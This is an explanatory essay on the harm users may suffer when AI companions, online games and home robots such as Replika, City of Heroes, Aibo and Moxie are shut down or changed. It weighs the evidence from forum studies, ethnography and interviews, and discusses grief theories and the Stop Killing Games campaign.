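# What happens to users when online worlds, social robots and AI companions are withdrawn

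## Abrupt withdrawal and the kinds of evidence that it harms people

When companies close or change online worlds, social robots and chatbots, some users react as though they had lost a friend or partner. The companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, and one user, whom the press calls Mike, had a few days' warning that he would lose Anne, the chatbot he had created on it. "I feel like I'm losing the love of my life," he told Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, according to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* (2025). The users who wrote to Banks knew they had been talking to software, but they thought their feelings about the connection were real.

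Anne was an AI companion, meaning a conversational AI that a user treats as a friend, partner or confidant, whether or not the company sold it for that purpose. Withdrawal means a provider's decision to end, restrict or alter a product that people already have a social bond with or through. The decision counts whether the company is out of money, is obeying a regulator, or thinks the new version is better. A user's own decision to delete an app does not count, though the ending can still hurt. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) quotes a married man who uninstalled a roleplay app because it was taking over his life and felt "broken" afterwards.

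Withdrawals take several forms. A provider can close a whole service, as happened with Soulmate. It can remove a feature, as the companion app Replika did in February 2023 when it stopped its chatbots from joining in erotic roleplay (sexual or romantic text exchanges). It can replace the model, the program that generates the replies, as OpenAI did in August 2025 when it made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and cut most users off from the older GPT-4o. It can also exclude one group of users. Character.AI, a site where people chat with invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat.

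The boundaries depend partly on what the user thought they were talking to. For someone whose companion was "ChatGPT", the arrival of GPT-5 was an update. For someone whose companion was "4o", it was a disappearance, and Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, a comparison of 30 such events, classify it that way. (They use "disruption" for the whole class of events and keep "withdrawal" for cases where a service, character or model vanishes. Here the word covers all of them.)

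### Why people bond with these products

In online worlds such as multiplayer games, people mostly bond with one another. If the world closes, they lose the place and their characters, but friends may find each other elsewhere. People bond with a robot or chatbot itself, so they lose that companion when it is withdrawn. Some products fall in between, such as Pet Society, a game that Electronic Arts closed in 2013. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) notes that the protest came from players who were still looking after their virtual pets.

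The older account of one-sided bonds comes from research on broadcasting. In 1956 Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described parasocial relationships, in which someone feels a bond with a figure, such as a television presenter, who cannot return it as a person would. AI companions fit this definition awkwardly. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) point out that a chatbot, unlike a television character, answers at once, at any hour, about the user's own life and with apparent care. The bond is still parasocial in that nobody is known to be returning it, but to the user it feels much more like a friendship.

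John Bowlby and Mary Ainsworth developed attachment theory to explain the tie between infants and caregivers. In Bowlby's model, which works something like a thermostat, a person seeks out a particular figure when threat or separation pushes their sense of security below a set point. That figure is a safe haven in distress and a secure base from which to explore when things are calm. Ainsworth distinguished attachment from the wider class of affectional bonds. An affectional bond is lasting, emotionally important and specific to one figure whom nobody else can replace. The person wants to stay close to that figure and is distressed by unwanted separation. The bond is an attachment only if the person also gets security from the figure.

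*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) cites an analysis by Linnea Laestadius and colleagues of 582 Reddit posts about Replika, written between 2017 and 2021, in which users described the app as both a safe haven and a secure base. Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads*, would not accept this as proof of attachment. They want an experiment that puts the person under stress, makes the companion available or unavailable, offers a matched alternative, and tests whether the person seeks out that particular companion. On their criteria, the Replika research by De Freitas and colleagues establishes only an affectional tie, because it records distress at a real interruption but never compares the companion with a substitute.

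Khan and Blagrove also complain that their field has abundant data on what people do when an agent disappears and almost none on what the agent provided before. This gap affects nearly every case of withdrawal, because researchers have mostly inferred users' bonds from their grief and so cannot use those bonds to explain it. The gap also matters in practice. If a chatbot was somebody's safe haven, its withdrawal causes distress and removes what they would have turned to for comfort. If it was a pleasant habit, the loss should be easier to absorb.

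### Ideas borrowed from the study of grief

Pauline Boss, a family therapist, coined the term ambiguous loss in the 1970s while studying the families of pilots missing in Vietnam. In *The Context and Process of Theory Development*, Boss (2016) defines it as a loss that stays unclear and unverified, and therefore unresolved. Families of the missing describe someone as "gone, but not for sure", while families of people with dementia say "here, but not here". The second description fits an altered chatbot. After February 2023, a Replika user's companion still greeted them but answered any sexual advance with "let's change the subject".

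Boss's theory, which she based on human families, starts from the premise that ambiguous loss is the most stressful kind because it has no official confirmation or ritual. If this also applies to AI companions, a closure with a definite date should be easier to get over than a companion that stays but seems changed. The forum posts that Poonsiriwong and colleagues read give some support to this. Users who thought the change was reversible kept trying to repair the companion, and one who repeatedly reloaded saved conversations wrote that "she will glitch, and die again". Users who saw the loss as final more often looked back on the relationship and moved on.

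Disenfranchised grief is Kenneth Doka's term for grief over a loss that a person cannot openly acknowledge, mourn in public or get support for, as *A Theoretical Study of the Hidden Wounds of War* explains. The standard example is an employee whose dog has died and who has to work the next day as if nothing had happened. *Animal ethical mourning* (2025) calls this situation frequent. One reason Doka gives for such grief is that other people do not recognise the relationship, which clearly applies to relationships with chatbots. This may also explain where the evidence comes from, because people who cannot mention the loss at home or at work will go where others accept it, which for chatbot users is usually a forum.

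In their dual process model of coping, Stroebe and Schut (2016, *Overload*) argue that grieving people alternate between attending to the loss itself and attending to the practical changes that follow it, and that they also need time off from both. A widow might spend the morning with old photographs and the afternoon learning to do the tax return. Stroebe and Schut designed the model for bereavement by death, but *'I'm tired of justifying why my life has stopped'* (2026), a study of young carers, treats it as applicable to any loss. Poonsiriwong and colleagues prefer it to the five stages of grief, because the stages assume steady progress towards an ending that a lost chatbot may not provide. Alternation also makes grief harder to measure, because someone who looks devastated one day will look fine the next, and a single post or questionnaire records only one of these states.

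### What each kind of evidence can show

Knox and colleagues count an AI companion as harmful if people end up worse off than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. By the same test, a withdrawal is harmful if users end up worse off than they would have been if the provider had kept the product running or ended it with more care. Distress after a withdrawal isn't enough to show harm, because someone the product was making lonelier could still be better off after it closed, despite a miserable fortnight. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, and research methods differ mainly in how closely they can approximate it.

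Press testimony is very weak evidence that withdrawal harms people. It appears quickly, carries a date and is vivid, and it can establish what the company announced and that some users react as Mike did. It cannot show how common that reaction is, because journalists have little reason to report on users who didn't mind.

Ethnography, in which a researcher spends time among users and interviews them at length, is better at recording what people do. Khan and Blagrove give real weight to interviews with owners of Sony's robot dog Aibo, who paid a repair firm to keep their own unit going when they could have adopted a working replacement. Because these owners spent money, their behaviour is harder to dismiss than a statement of affection. But the method covers few people, and a researcher who arrives after the closure has only memories of the time before.

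Open-ended surveys let users describe the loss in their own terms. Banks got ethics approval for her Soulmate study within about 24 hours and collected answers from 58 users around the time of the shutdown, which left little time for hindsight to affect their answers. But such a survey has no baseline, so it cannot measure how much anyone changed.

Forum posts are numerous, and nobody wrote them to please a researcher, but counts of them need care. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report more than 80,000 posts about endings with AI companions in five Reddit communities. A language model picked these out, flagging 28% of the 307,717 posts it screened. When two of the researchers coded 500 random posts by hand, they found that 10% were relevant, which would imply a total closer to 31,000. The more detailed claims rest on about 800 posts that the researchers read closely. Such reading is good for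 finding out what kinds of reaction there are, but not how common each one is.

In an imagined-scenario study, researchers ask people to imagine a loss and say how they would feel. De Freitas and colleagues had 120 Replika users imagine that various things ceased to exist. On a 100-point scale, expected mourning averaged 64 for Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. Expected disappointment was about the same for Replika as for a favourite app or car, which suggests that the mourning ratings reflected something other than annoyance. The design allows clean comparisons, and versions that randomly assign people to different scenarios can isolate a cause. However, it measures only how people expect to feel, and their predictions may be wrong.

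The interrupted time series comes closest to the missing comparison. Researchers fit the trend before a dated event, project it forward, and treat the gap between projection and reality as the effect. In simplified form the model that Do and colleagues use is

*y* = *a* + *bt* + *cx* + *D*(*θ* + *ψt*)

where *y* is the measured outcome on day *t*, counted from the event; *a* and *b* are the earlier level and trend; *x* is the same outcome in communities the event did not touch; and *D* is 0 before the event and 1 from that day on. The jump at the event is *θ*, and *ψ* is the change in slope afterwards. Do and colleagues applied this to about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments around 19 events, from 90 days before each to 14 days after, with forums on films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa as the untouched communities. For an average event, the odds that a post or comment registered as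 anxious rose by 10.1%. If 5% had registered as anxious before, that would mean roughly 5.5% after.

The method deals well with slow trends and shifts in the general mood, but it cannot rule out the effect of something else that happened on the same day. Do and colleagues' average also probably overstates the effect of an ordinary withdrawal. Except where users lost access altogether, they included an event only if someone had documented a negative reaction to it.

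### Weaknesses that most of the studies share

The samples are self-selected. De Freitas and colleagues recruited their 120 users through Replika's official forums, with the help of the company's chief executive. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts protesting the removal of GPT-4o, which came from only 381 accounts over nine days. Before-and-after comparisons have the same problem, because an upsetting event changes who posts. In the Replika forums, De Freitas and colleagues counted 3,072 posts in the 33 days before the roleplay change and 9,721 in the 26 days after, about four times as many per day. Some of the darker tone may come from people who had not been posting before.

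Distress may also predate the loss. De Freitas and colleagues raise this problem with earlier research on companion apps, since people who are already struggling may be more likely to start using one, or a third factor may cause both the struggling and the use. Many of the Soulmate users told Banks about earlier bereavement or isolation. Researchers who survey users only after a closure cannot distinguish distress it caused from distress that was already there. But Stroebe and Schut argue that a loss does more damage to someone who already has more than they can manage, so earlier distress among users is a reason both to doubt the size of an estimated harm and to worry about those users.

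It is also hard to infer symptoms from what people write. To detect anxiety or suicidal thinking, Do and colleagues used software that learned from word patterns in forums such as r/anxiety and r/SuicideWatch, with a reported accuracy of around 90%. If the error rate were constant, the errors would largely cancel out in a before-and-after comparison. But a closure could itself raise the error rate, because it fills a forum with talk of loss and goodbyes, which is also how people in crisis write. Lai adds that users write protest posts for an audience and may heighten the grief for effect. Do and colleagues accept the limit and present their results as changes in what communities express, not in anyone's clinical condition.

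These studies also include no clinical follow-up of the posters. Do and colleagues stop at 14 days, and the Replika comparison covers about a month. Chronic grief lasts longer than that, so these periods are too short to show whether users recovered or whether some of them became ill.

The largest gap in the evidence is the share of users whom a withdrawal harmed, which forum posts cannot show, however many there are. People who did not care, or who were glad to have the time back, have little reason to post or to answer a survey about loss, though a few of the posts that Poonsiriwong and colleagues collected go no further than "that is annoying to me." Forum data can also miss the worst cases, because young children whose robots stop talking are unlikely to post on Reddit, and adults who become seriously depressed may stop posting there.

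## Online worlds that closed

Online games were shutting down long before companion chatbots existed, and a few researchers followed the players long enough to see what they did next. The best-known case is *Uru: Ages Beyond Myst*, an online spin-off of the puzzle game *Myst*. Uru was still being tested when its servers closed on 9 February 2004, and the full version never opened.

### How Uru's players stayed together

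*Communities of Play*, by the game researcher and designer Celia Pearce (2008), puts the number of players who lost their world at about 10,000. They called the day it closed Black Monday or Black Tuesday, depending on their time zone, and themselves refugees. Most were baby boomers, according to The Video Game Library's page on the book, which would make them roughly 40 to 58 at the time. Pearce treats the closure as a trauma that the players shared, which is a strong term for the end of a test version but fits how much work they put into staying together.

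Pearce studied The Gathering of Uru, a group that had met inside the game and went looking for another online world. Many members settled in There.com and others in Second Life, where users could make their own clothes, objects and buildings. Players had been able to add very little to Uru itself, but in the new worlds they recreated its artefacts and founded what Pearce calls "ethnic" Uru communities. There.com's existing residents ostracised the newcomers at first. Over time the newcomers mixed Uru's culture with that of their new home, and some became community leaders.

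There.com then closed too, in March 2010 (Pearce, 2010). *Audiencias creativas y cibermundos*, an ethnography of its users after the closure, describes much the same behaviour in a wider population. The users gathered on forums and in Facebook groups, tried one virtual world after another, and worked hard to keep their community together.

The two closures produced similar findings, but both come from ethnography, which favours such findings because it follows the people who stay in the group. Pearce writes that an "unknown number" of Uru players moved to other games. Her account would not include anyone who logged off in February 2004, felt miserable and never spoke to the others again, or anyone who simply moved on to other interests. According to a blogger's notes on her book (2011), Pearce did the fieldwork between March 2004 and September 2005, so it began a month after the closure and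 had to rely on players' memories of Uru itself. Pearce was also something of an ally to the players. By 2007 she was helping Turner Broadcasting reunite the scattered players to make a business case for reopening the game, according to her *Communities of Play* web page.

Uru did reopen that year. Cyan, its developer, had let fans run their own servers before then. The commercial relaunch closed in 2008, and Cyan brought the game back in 2010, free to play. Some chatbot users get stuck trying to repair a changed companion, but the Uru players who refused to accept that the closure was final were right, and their refusal helped bring the game back. Such hope is not always a failure to grieve.

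### City of Heroes and the secret server

City of Heroes, a game in which players invented superheroes and fought crime together, had been running for eight years when its publisher, NCsoft, announced on 31 August 2012 that it would close. More than 20,000 people signed a petition against the closure, and crowds of players protested in the game's starting district with their heroes carrying torches. NCsoft replied that it had looked for a suitable buyer but had not found one, and it shut down the servers on 30 November.

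In 2013, players also pledged more than $600,000 on Kickstarter towards a replacement game that a volunteer team had yet to build. A smaller group had already obtained the original game's server code and was running a private, invitation-only copy, which it kept secret for about six years for fear that NCsoft would sue. When the secret came out in April 2019, many former players were furious that people they knew had been playing the game while they mourned it. The code soon became public and several open servers appeared. NCsoft granted the largest, Homecoming, an official licence in January 2024.

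The licence came more than eleven years after the closure. Volunteers did the technical work at their own legal risk, and players who had lost interest by 2019 got nothing from it. Still, the volunteers kept the game going without its publisher, which is often said to be impossible, and the publisher eventually found terms it could accept.

### Star Wars Galaxies, which changed before it closed

Star Wars Galaxies lost many of its players' loyalty while its servers were still running. The game opened in 2003 and let players live fairly ordinary lives as tailors, dancers or doctors, as well as fight. They could combine skills from more than 30 professions. In November 2005 its operator, Sony Online Entertainment, replaced this system with nine fixed classes and made combat faster and more like a shooting game. It also let any beginner choose to be a Jedi, a status that some players had spent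 months earning. The company announced the change about two weeks ahead, just after it had started selling an expansion built for the old system, and later offered refunds.

The world kept its name, planets and characters, but many players felt that the game they knew had gone. This is close to ambiguous loss, since they could still log in. Many cancelled their subscriptions. The game itself closed on 15 December 2011. The company had given almost six months' notice and arranged a final in-game event, and people logged in to spend the last minutes together.

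Players have rebuilt both versions of Star Wars Galaxies. SWGEmu, a long-running volunteer project, set out to restore the game as it stood before the 2005 changes, while SWG Legends runs the redesigned version that closed in 2011. The redesign changed the game enough that some players spent years undoing it, but others liked the result enough to preserve it. By 2011 the players who disliked the new version had mostly left and those who remained were attached to it, so the redesign and the closure affected different groups. Any provider that considers reversing an unpopular change faces the same problem, because after a while restoring the old version takes the new one away from users who have come to like it.

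### Pet Society and a loss that friends could not replace

Pet Society was a Facebook game in which people fed, washed and dressed a cartoon animal and furnished its house. Electronic Arts announced in April 2013 that it would close the game, and shut it down that June. Players lost their pets but hardly any friendships, because those who visited one another's pets were mostly friends on Facebook already and could keep in touch there.

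The Uru group's way of coping was of little use to Pet Society players. People who remember the same city can rebuild it and recognise one another there, but a pet that one person has looked after for years means little to anyone else. In this respect Pet Society resembles the later companion apps, whose users have sometimes tried to rebuild a lost character on another platform. There is very little evidence about Pet Society's players. Knox and colleagues mention the protest in one sentence of a paper that maps possible harms without testing for them, and it isn't known how many players objected or how long it bothered them.

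### What players did when they knew the end was coming

Game companies' servers log what every player does, including those who never protest. Kang, Blackburn and colleagues (2017), in *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped*, obtained such logs for ArcheAge, a Korean fantasy game in which thousands of people share a world, farm, build houses, trade and fight. The logs record about 275 million actions by 81,174 players during a closed beta test, a trial run for a limited number of players, which lasted about eleven weeks from December 2011 to February 2012. When the test ended, the company deleted every character and possession.

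Kang and colleagues wanted to know whether people abandon their rules when nothing they do can have lasting consequences. They compared players who stayed until the end with players who had quit earlier of their own accord. People in both groups had a last day on which penalties no longer mattered, but only the stayers reached it together. For each player and each kind of action, the researchers marked a last day as unusually high if

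*a*(last day) > *m* + 2*s*

where *a* is how often the player performed the action, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation over that player's earlier days. They looked for unusually low days in a similar way. Among the 22,945 players who had logged in on at least five days, 41% showed at least one unusual action on their last day. That figure means little by itself, because the researchers tracked dozens of actions and some would cross the line on any ordinary day. The difference between stayers and leavers is more telling.

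| | Stayed until the wipe | Quit earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Did much more of | Exchanging mail, trading items, making items, forming parties | Exchanging mail, deleting their own characters, killing other players |
| Did much less of | Gaining levels, changing abilities, completing quests | Gaining levels, changing abilities, completing quests |
| Rank of player-killing among the actions that rose | 48th | 6th |

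Players who stayed stopped investing in their characters, which had no future. The paper's title comes from the saying, often credited to Martin Luther, that one should plant an apple tree even if the world ends tomorrow. These players also became more sociable. They made more items, probably because crafting in ArcheAge can fail and failure no longer had lasting consequences. The researchers had expected a spending spree in the last week, since the players' money was about to vanish, but did not find one.

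In ArcheAge, killing a character of one's own race counts as murder and carries penalties. Murders were common at the start of the test, fell relative to permitted combat, and rose again in roughly the last third. In the final two weeks, 334 players committed at least one. Kang and colleagues call these players outliers. They were only 0.4% of all participants, but most participants had stopped playing long before the end. The logs show that at least 3,150 players stayed, so murderers made up at most about a tenth of the late population.

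The mood of the chat hardly changed. The researchers scored words from 1 (unpleasant) to 9 (pleasant), and daily averages in the public channels mostly stayed near 5.4. In the channels where groups of players talked among themselves, the scores did not fall as the end approached, and in one they rose. This is limited evidence of contentment, because people who are sad to part often write warm things to each other, and this method would score "thank you, I'll miss playing with you" as fairly cheerful. The researchers also had no access to private messages.

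The result shouldn't be applied directly to City of Heroes or to a companion app, mainly because ArcheAge's testers had joined a trial of a game that was coming back. Three earlier trials had already ended, and the testers lost a character a few weeks old and could soon make another. The study is still evidence against the idea that announcing an end date will cause widespread disorder, at least where people lose little and lose it together. It also shows that people use the remaining time to contact one another, which they can't do if the provider gives no notice.

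None of these studies measured players' wellbeing. Pearce followed a group for about eighteen months, which is long for this subject, but she recorded the life of a community. Kang and colleagues have no data from after the wipe. Neither they nor the ethnographers gave players a clinical questionnaire, and no long-term study appears to have compared players' mental health before and after a world closed. The claim that gamers recover well from closures may well be true of most players, but nobody has shown it, because the evidence is limited to the visible activity of those who stayed in touch.

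### Stop Killing Games

Since 2024, players who object to closures have sought legislation. That year, Ubisoft shut down its racing game The Crew, which stopped working for everyone who had bought it. In response, the YouTuber Ross Scott started a consumer campaign called Stop Killing Games. In Europe, the campaign mainly used a citizens' initiative, which lets a million EU citizens oblige the European Commission to consider a request for legislation and reply. The initiative gathered 1,294,188 valid signatures and met the national thresholds in 24 member states, according to the European Commission (2026).

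The campaign asks for less than its name suggests. Publishers could still end support whenever they liked, but they would have to leave the game playable, for example by releasing an offline version or letting players run their own servers. They would keep their intellectual property and would not have to maintain the game. The organisers also told EU institutions that they wanted the rule to apply only to games not yet made. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the European Citizens' Initiative* (2026), its formal reply of 16 June, reports these details and accepts much of the campaign's description of the problem. The campaign has documented hundreds of shutdowns, and few publishers take steps to keep their games playable. More often players do so, by reverse-engineering the software or building private servers.

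Publishers answered through their trade bodies, Video Games Europe and the European Games Developer Federation. They argued that they might have to re-engineer games extensively to run without company servers, that unsupported games become unsafe for players, and that many games contain music, brands or software licensed only for a limited time. The European consumer organisation BEUC and its French member replied that some single-player games contact a server only to check that the player has paid, and could easily go on working without it. Both sides are right about some games, because they have different kinds in mind. A world like Star Wars Galaxies runs mostly on the company's machines and uses someone else's characters, so an exit plan for it would be expensive. The cost should be lower if developers plan for closure from the start, which is presumably why the organisers left existing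 games out.

The Commission sided with the publishers on the main question, saying that a legal duty to keep games playable would be disproportionate given publishers' intellectual property rights, the cost to them and the security risks. It pointed instead to existing consumer law. If someone pays in advance for five years and the provider stops after four, the customer is owed a refund for the fifth. If the contract has no fixed length, the refund depends on how long a buyer could reasonably have expected the game to last, and players should also get back money they had converted into in-game currency but not spent. The EU's highest court has not yet ruled on how these provisions apply.

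The consumer organisations told the Commission that people mainly want to keep access to their games and care less about compensation. This fits how the players of Uru and City of Heroes behaved, but it is the organisations' own interpretation, and complaints come from the most annoyed customers. A playable copy would not have brought back everyone who used to play, but it would have spared the remaining players years of rebuilding.

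The Commission's alternative is a voluntary code of conduct on how to end a game. The Commission promised to start talks with publishers and consumer groups by the end of the year (*Commission will engage with industry following European Citizens' Initiative*, 2026). The British government said it had no plans to change the law. A California bill would require publishers to provide a way to keep playing a discontinued game unless security or legal reasons made that impossible, and a state senate committee passed it on 29 June (Rodriguez-Amat, 2026, *Stop Killing Videogames*). In October the US congressman Ritchie Torres announced a federal bill on game ownership that would also cover decommissioned online games (Wilde, 2026, *US lawmaker calls videogame purchases rentals disguised as sales*).

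The campaign's main hope in Europe is now to have the European Parliament amend the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law, as Techdirt's *Stop Killing Games Pivots To Amending Digital Fairness Act In EU* (2026) reported after the Commission's refusal. PC Gamer's *Stop Killing Games says the fight goes on* quotes a video in which Scott claimed majority support in the Parliament, but a vote on an actual amendment would be a much harder test. The Commission presented its proposal for the act on 11 November 2026. The main changes for games described in *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (Petrov, 2026) are bans on selling paid loot boxes and pay-to-win items to under-18s, and a requirement that games show what their virtual currency costs in real money. The games industry reacted with alarm within hours, according to The Scottish Games Network's *The EU Digital Fairness Act* (2026).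 Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final text, so the campaign has time to seek its amendment, but as of late 2026 EU law does not require a publisher to leave a game playable after shutting it down.

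## Home robots that lost repair or server support: Aibo, Jibo and Moxie

Unlike an online game that has closed, a home robot stays with its owner after its maker stops supporting it. How much it can still do depends on where its software runs and whether anyone can repair it.

Moxie, a companion robot for young children, divided its computing between the robot and remote servers. It used its own processors to track the room and the people in it. *Social and Emotional Skills Training with Embodied Moxie* (2020) explains that this was partly for privacy, because raw video never left the robot. Conversation depended on the internet. In a robot of this kind, the child's words go to a remote server, where software produces a reply for the robot to speak. The software runs on a server because it needs more computing power than a small robot can easily hold, and because the company can improve it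 there without touching the robots. If the company stops paying for the servers, the motors, camera and screen still work, but the robot can no longer hold a conversation.

A robot that never needed a server can still fail, because joints and motors wear out and often only the maker produces the parts. This happened to Aibo, Sony's robot dog.

### Aibo's repairers and funerals

Sony began selling the original Aibo robot dog in 1999 and ended the line in 2006. *The Lifecycle of Social Robots* (Kamino, Šabanović and Jung, 2024), an interview study of robot owners and the companies that serve them, reports that Sony stopped supporting the first generation and making parts for it in 2014. The dogs carried their software on board, so neither decision disabled them. Owners lost them one at a time over many years, as they broke down.

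Emiko Norimatsu, who helps run the repair firm A-FUN, told the researchers that owners had thought Aibo couldn't die because someone could always replace a part. Sony's announcement ended that belief. A former Sony engineer founded A-FUN in 2011, but the firm didn't start repairing Aibos until 2014. By then, many disappointed owners had thrown out dogs that needed repair. Some were presumably fixable, so their owners may have given them up unnecessarily.

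A repair can cost as much as $700 and takes at least two weeks, and A-FUN doesn't promise that it will work. A membership scheme lowers the average cost to roughly $70 to $100. The repairers don't remove scratches from the body, because owners regard them as a record of their life with the dog and say it becomes a different dog without them.

A-FUN repairs Aibos with parts from other Aibos. When Sony's support ended, a few owners who had several gave one up so that A-FUN could repair others. Later donors were often people whose parents had died and who felt guilty about throwing away a parent's Aibo. Refurbishing one Aibo takes parts from five or six donated Aibos.

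Before A-FUN dismantles the donor dogs, a Buddhist temple holds a funeral for them. Staff arrange the dogs on an altar with their heads raised, each tagged with its family name and where it lived. A monk then chants sutras and offers incense for about an hour. A-FUN arranges funerals for 60 to 70 dogs a year but can't serve every owner who wants one.

These funerals partly show how deeply people grieve for robots, as news reports often say, but they are also a step in supplying spare parts, and 60 or 70 a year is very few compared with the number of Aibos Sony sold. Norimatsu reports that owners are usually glad afterwards that their dog could be useful, but she provides the service, and the study did not measure owners' grief before and after a funeral. If Boss is right that the lack of ritual makes an unclear loss harder to bear, the funerals should help, and nothing in the interviews contradicts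 that.

### Owners who feared a withdrawal that had not come

Kamino and colleagues also interviewed 13 owners in the Tokyo area, aged 31 to 76, about how they imagined the end of their relationship with their robot. They owned Sony's newer aibo (now spelt in lower case), Sharp's small humanoid RoBoHoN or the soft, warm LOVOT, all of which still had company support. Half had owned their robots for 16 months or less, although two had owned theirs for more than five years. The researchers recruited the participants through earlier fieldwork with robot owners, which probably favoured enthusiasts.

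Several aibo owners were stockpiling parts. One woman had chosen an aibo over a real dog because she feared losing a pet, and now she most feared the end of product support. This looks like grief in advance. Studies of closures miss this harm of withdrawal because it affects people whose product may never be withdrawn.

But more of the owners worried that their robots would outlast them. Three friends had promised to look after one another's aibos. Before buying a LOVOT, another owner had checked that its maker, Groove X, would take it back after her death. Sony and Groove X place returned robots with new owners, often hospitals and care homes.

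One man had inherited his mother's aibo, which had been with her when she died in hospital, at a time when human visitors were not allowed. The robot's recognition software mistook him for her because they looked alike, so it came up to him every day. He found this so hard to watch that he and his wife erased its memories. They still play with it at the time of day when his mother did. His wife worries about what will happen to it when she dies, but she also laughed that she turns it on and off whenever it suits her.

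Sharp and Groove X offer to move a robot's software into a new body when the old one cannot be repaired. One LOVOT owner said he would be grateful for this after a fire. An aibo owner said she would not know how to accept a new body with the old memories. Such a transfer may therefore comfort some owners and disturb others, so a company would have to ask each owner whether they want it.

### Jibo's farewell

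Jibo was a tabletop robot about a foot tall, with a round screen for a face, and its main appeal was charm. Its maker raised $3.7 million through crowdfunding, missed its deadlines and delivered the first robots to backers in September 2017, according to *Goodnight, Sweet Bot*. By then Amazon was selling a smart speaker for nearly $700 less than Jibo, which had a list price of $899. In November 2018 the company withdrew its business registration and sold its technology to an investment firm.

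In March 2019, Jibo robots across the United States and Canada began telling owners in a farewell speech that their servers would soon be shut down. The speech ended with the words "I want to say I've really enjoyed our time together", thanks and a dance. *Does Siri Have a Soul?* (2020), a paper on voice assistants, says the robot then fell silent forever.

Gizmodo's *Failed Robot Toy Jibo Tells Users Goodbye* reported that Jibo would lose only some of its functions. Owners would no longer be able to start a conversation with "Hey Jibo", and the robot would probably stop answering questions and storing photographs. Owners learned from a second message that most of the menu buttons would still work, so Jibo could presumably still dance. They had a warning, then a wait, and then a robot that moved but did not understand them. That is close to the "here, but not here" kind of ambiguous loss,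 though owners who had mainly wanted a dancing toy may have lost little.

Owners got almost no other help. When Gizmodo's reporter followed the suggestion in the speech to visit the company's website, the videos would not load, the support page led to a security warning, and emails to the company bounced.

The Associated Press interviewed Christal White, a marketing and customer service director in Texas. Jibo had played word games with her children, but it also interrupted her conference calls, and she and her husband were already talking about moving it to another room. The robot's end still saddened her. Her account suggests that people can mourn a product they were already tired of, so sadness at a shutdown is poor evidence of how much someone used the product or depended on it.

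People also mourn robots publicly online. In the Carnegie Mellon University study *Death of a Robot*, Carter, Reig and colleagues (2020) collected Twitter reactions to the ends of Jibo, the home robot Kuri and NASA's Mars rover Opportunity. They mixed these with reactions to the deaths of people and animals and the loss of other objects, removed identifying details, and asked participants to guess whether each tweet was about a person, an animal, a robot or another object. Participants guessed that most of the tweets were about humans. In a larger set of tweets, most of those about Opportunity addressed the rover as "you" or called it "he" or "she". But people used "R.I.P." almost only for humans and animals.

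This is good evidence that people use the language of death for robots, but much weaker evidence that they feel a similar grief. Someone who reads "so sad to hear this" with the name removed would sensibly guess that it refers to a person, whatever the writer felt. The finding about pronouns comes from a machine that nobody had at home, and many people who tweeted about it were probably joining strangers in a public reaction. The reluctance to write "R.I.P." suggests that at least some of them knew they were mourning something different from a person.

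### Moxie's shutdown

The Californian company Embodied released Moxie in 2020 to help children practise taking turns, making eye contact and managing their feelings. Fortune (2022) reported that the robot cost $1,000 plus $39 a month and that adults used it too. One customer, a 30-year-old with depression and no friends, had written to Embodied that "Moxie keeps me going." Coverage of the shutdown was almost entirely about children, and what happened to adult users like this one is unknown.

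In the second week of December 2024, Embodied told customers that it was closing and that every Moxie, then priced at $799, would stop working, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024). In its *Closing FAQs*, Embodied said that a lead investor had withdrawn from a funding round at the last minute and that it had not found a replacement in time. It did not know when the servers would shut down, but thought it would probably be within days. It would have no staff to answer questions and could not offer refunds. If someone bought the company or its assets, it would try to prioritize customers who had bought a Moxie in the previous 30 days, some of them as a Christmas present. Embodied described the notice as a courtesy because its terms of service allowed it to stop the service without any.

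Embodied gave parents a letter to help them explain the closure to their children. It was written as if from the Global Robotics Lab, the laboratory that Moxie comes from in its backstory. Using a story the children already knew may have made the explanation easier to follow, but parents still had to deliver the news and handle their children's reactions.

Videos of crying children soon spread online. In a TikTok video that Sara Harrison describes in an MIT Technology Review feature, a child says, "I don't want her to leave" (quoted by Longreads, 2026). One parent wrote that their autistic child was devastated, and another hoped for a couple of days to say goodbye. CCCB Lab's *Technogrief* describes a father telling his daughter that the company had run out of money and that somebody might buy it and make Moxie work again. He told her to play with the robot as much as she could for now, but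 could not say how long it would keep working.

In the end, she had about seven weeks. The servers ran until 30 January 2025, according to Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?*. Families could have used that time to prepare a child, but Embodied had told them to expect days. For most of those weeks, some children must have switched the robot on each morning without knowing whether it would respond. Embodied was trying to keep the service going as long as it could, and a company without money may not be able to name a date, but a firm date would have helped parents more than the extra weeks did.

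### OpenMoxie

Embodied said in its closing notice that Moxie could not run without the company's servers, because nobody could replicate those services locally. Later in December, in a statement that OSnews quotes, it announced that some of its former engineers were writing OpenMoxie, a server program that owners could run on a computer at home. Embodied planned to publish the source code. According to AppleInsider's *Moxie robot may be saved by a last-minute open-sourcing effort*, the robot would need an update over the internet before it could connect to the home computer.

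Embodied was failing, but it managed to release OpenMoxie in a few weeks, before its servers closed. Stop Killing Games wants roughly the same from game publishers. In a letter to customers, *OpenMoxie Release*, the company told them to install the update while its servers were still running. It offered no warranty or technical support and referred people with questions to a Reddit forum.

Setting up OpenMoxie takes some confidence with computers. The owner has to install Docker, a program for running packaged software, create a folder, save a configuration file in it and type commands into a terminal. The setup also involves an OpenAI account, so conversation presumably still depends on a remote company, though a different one. A parent who managed all this could restore features such as the daily missions and reading activities. Six Degrees of Robotics points out that owners who missed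 the update before 30 January were in a much worse position.

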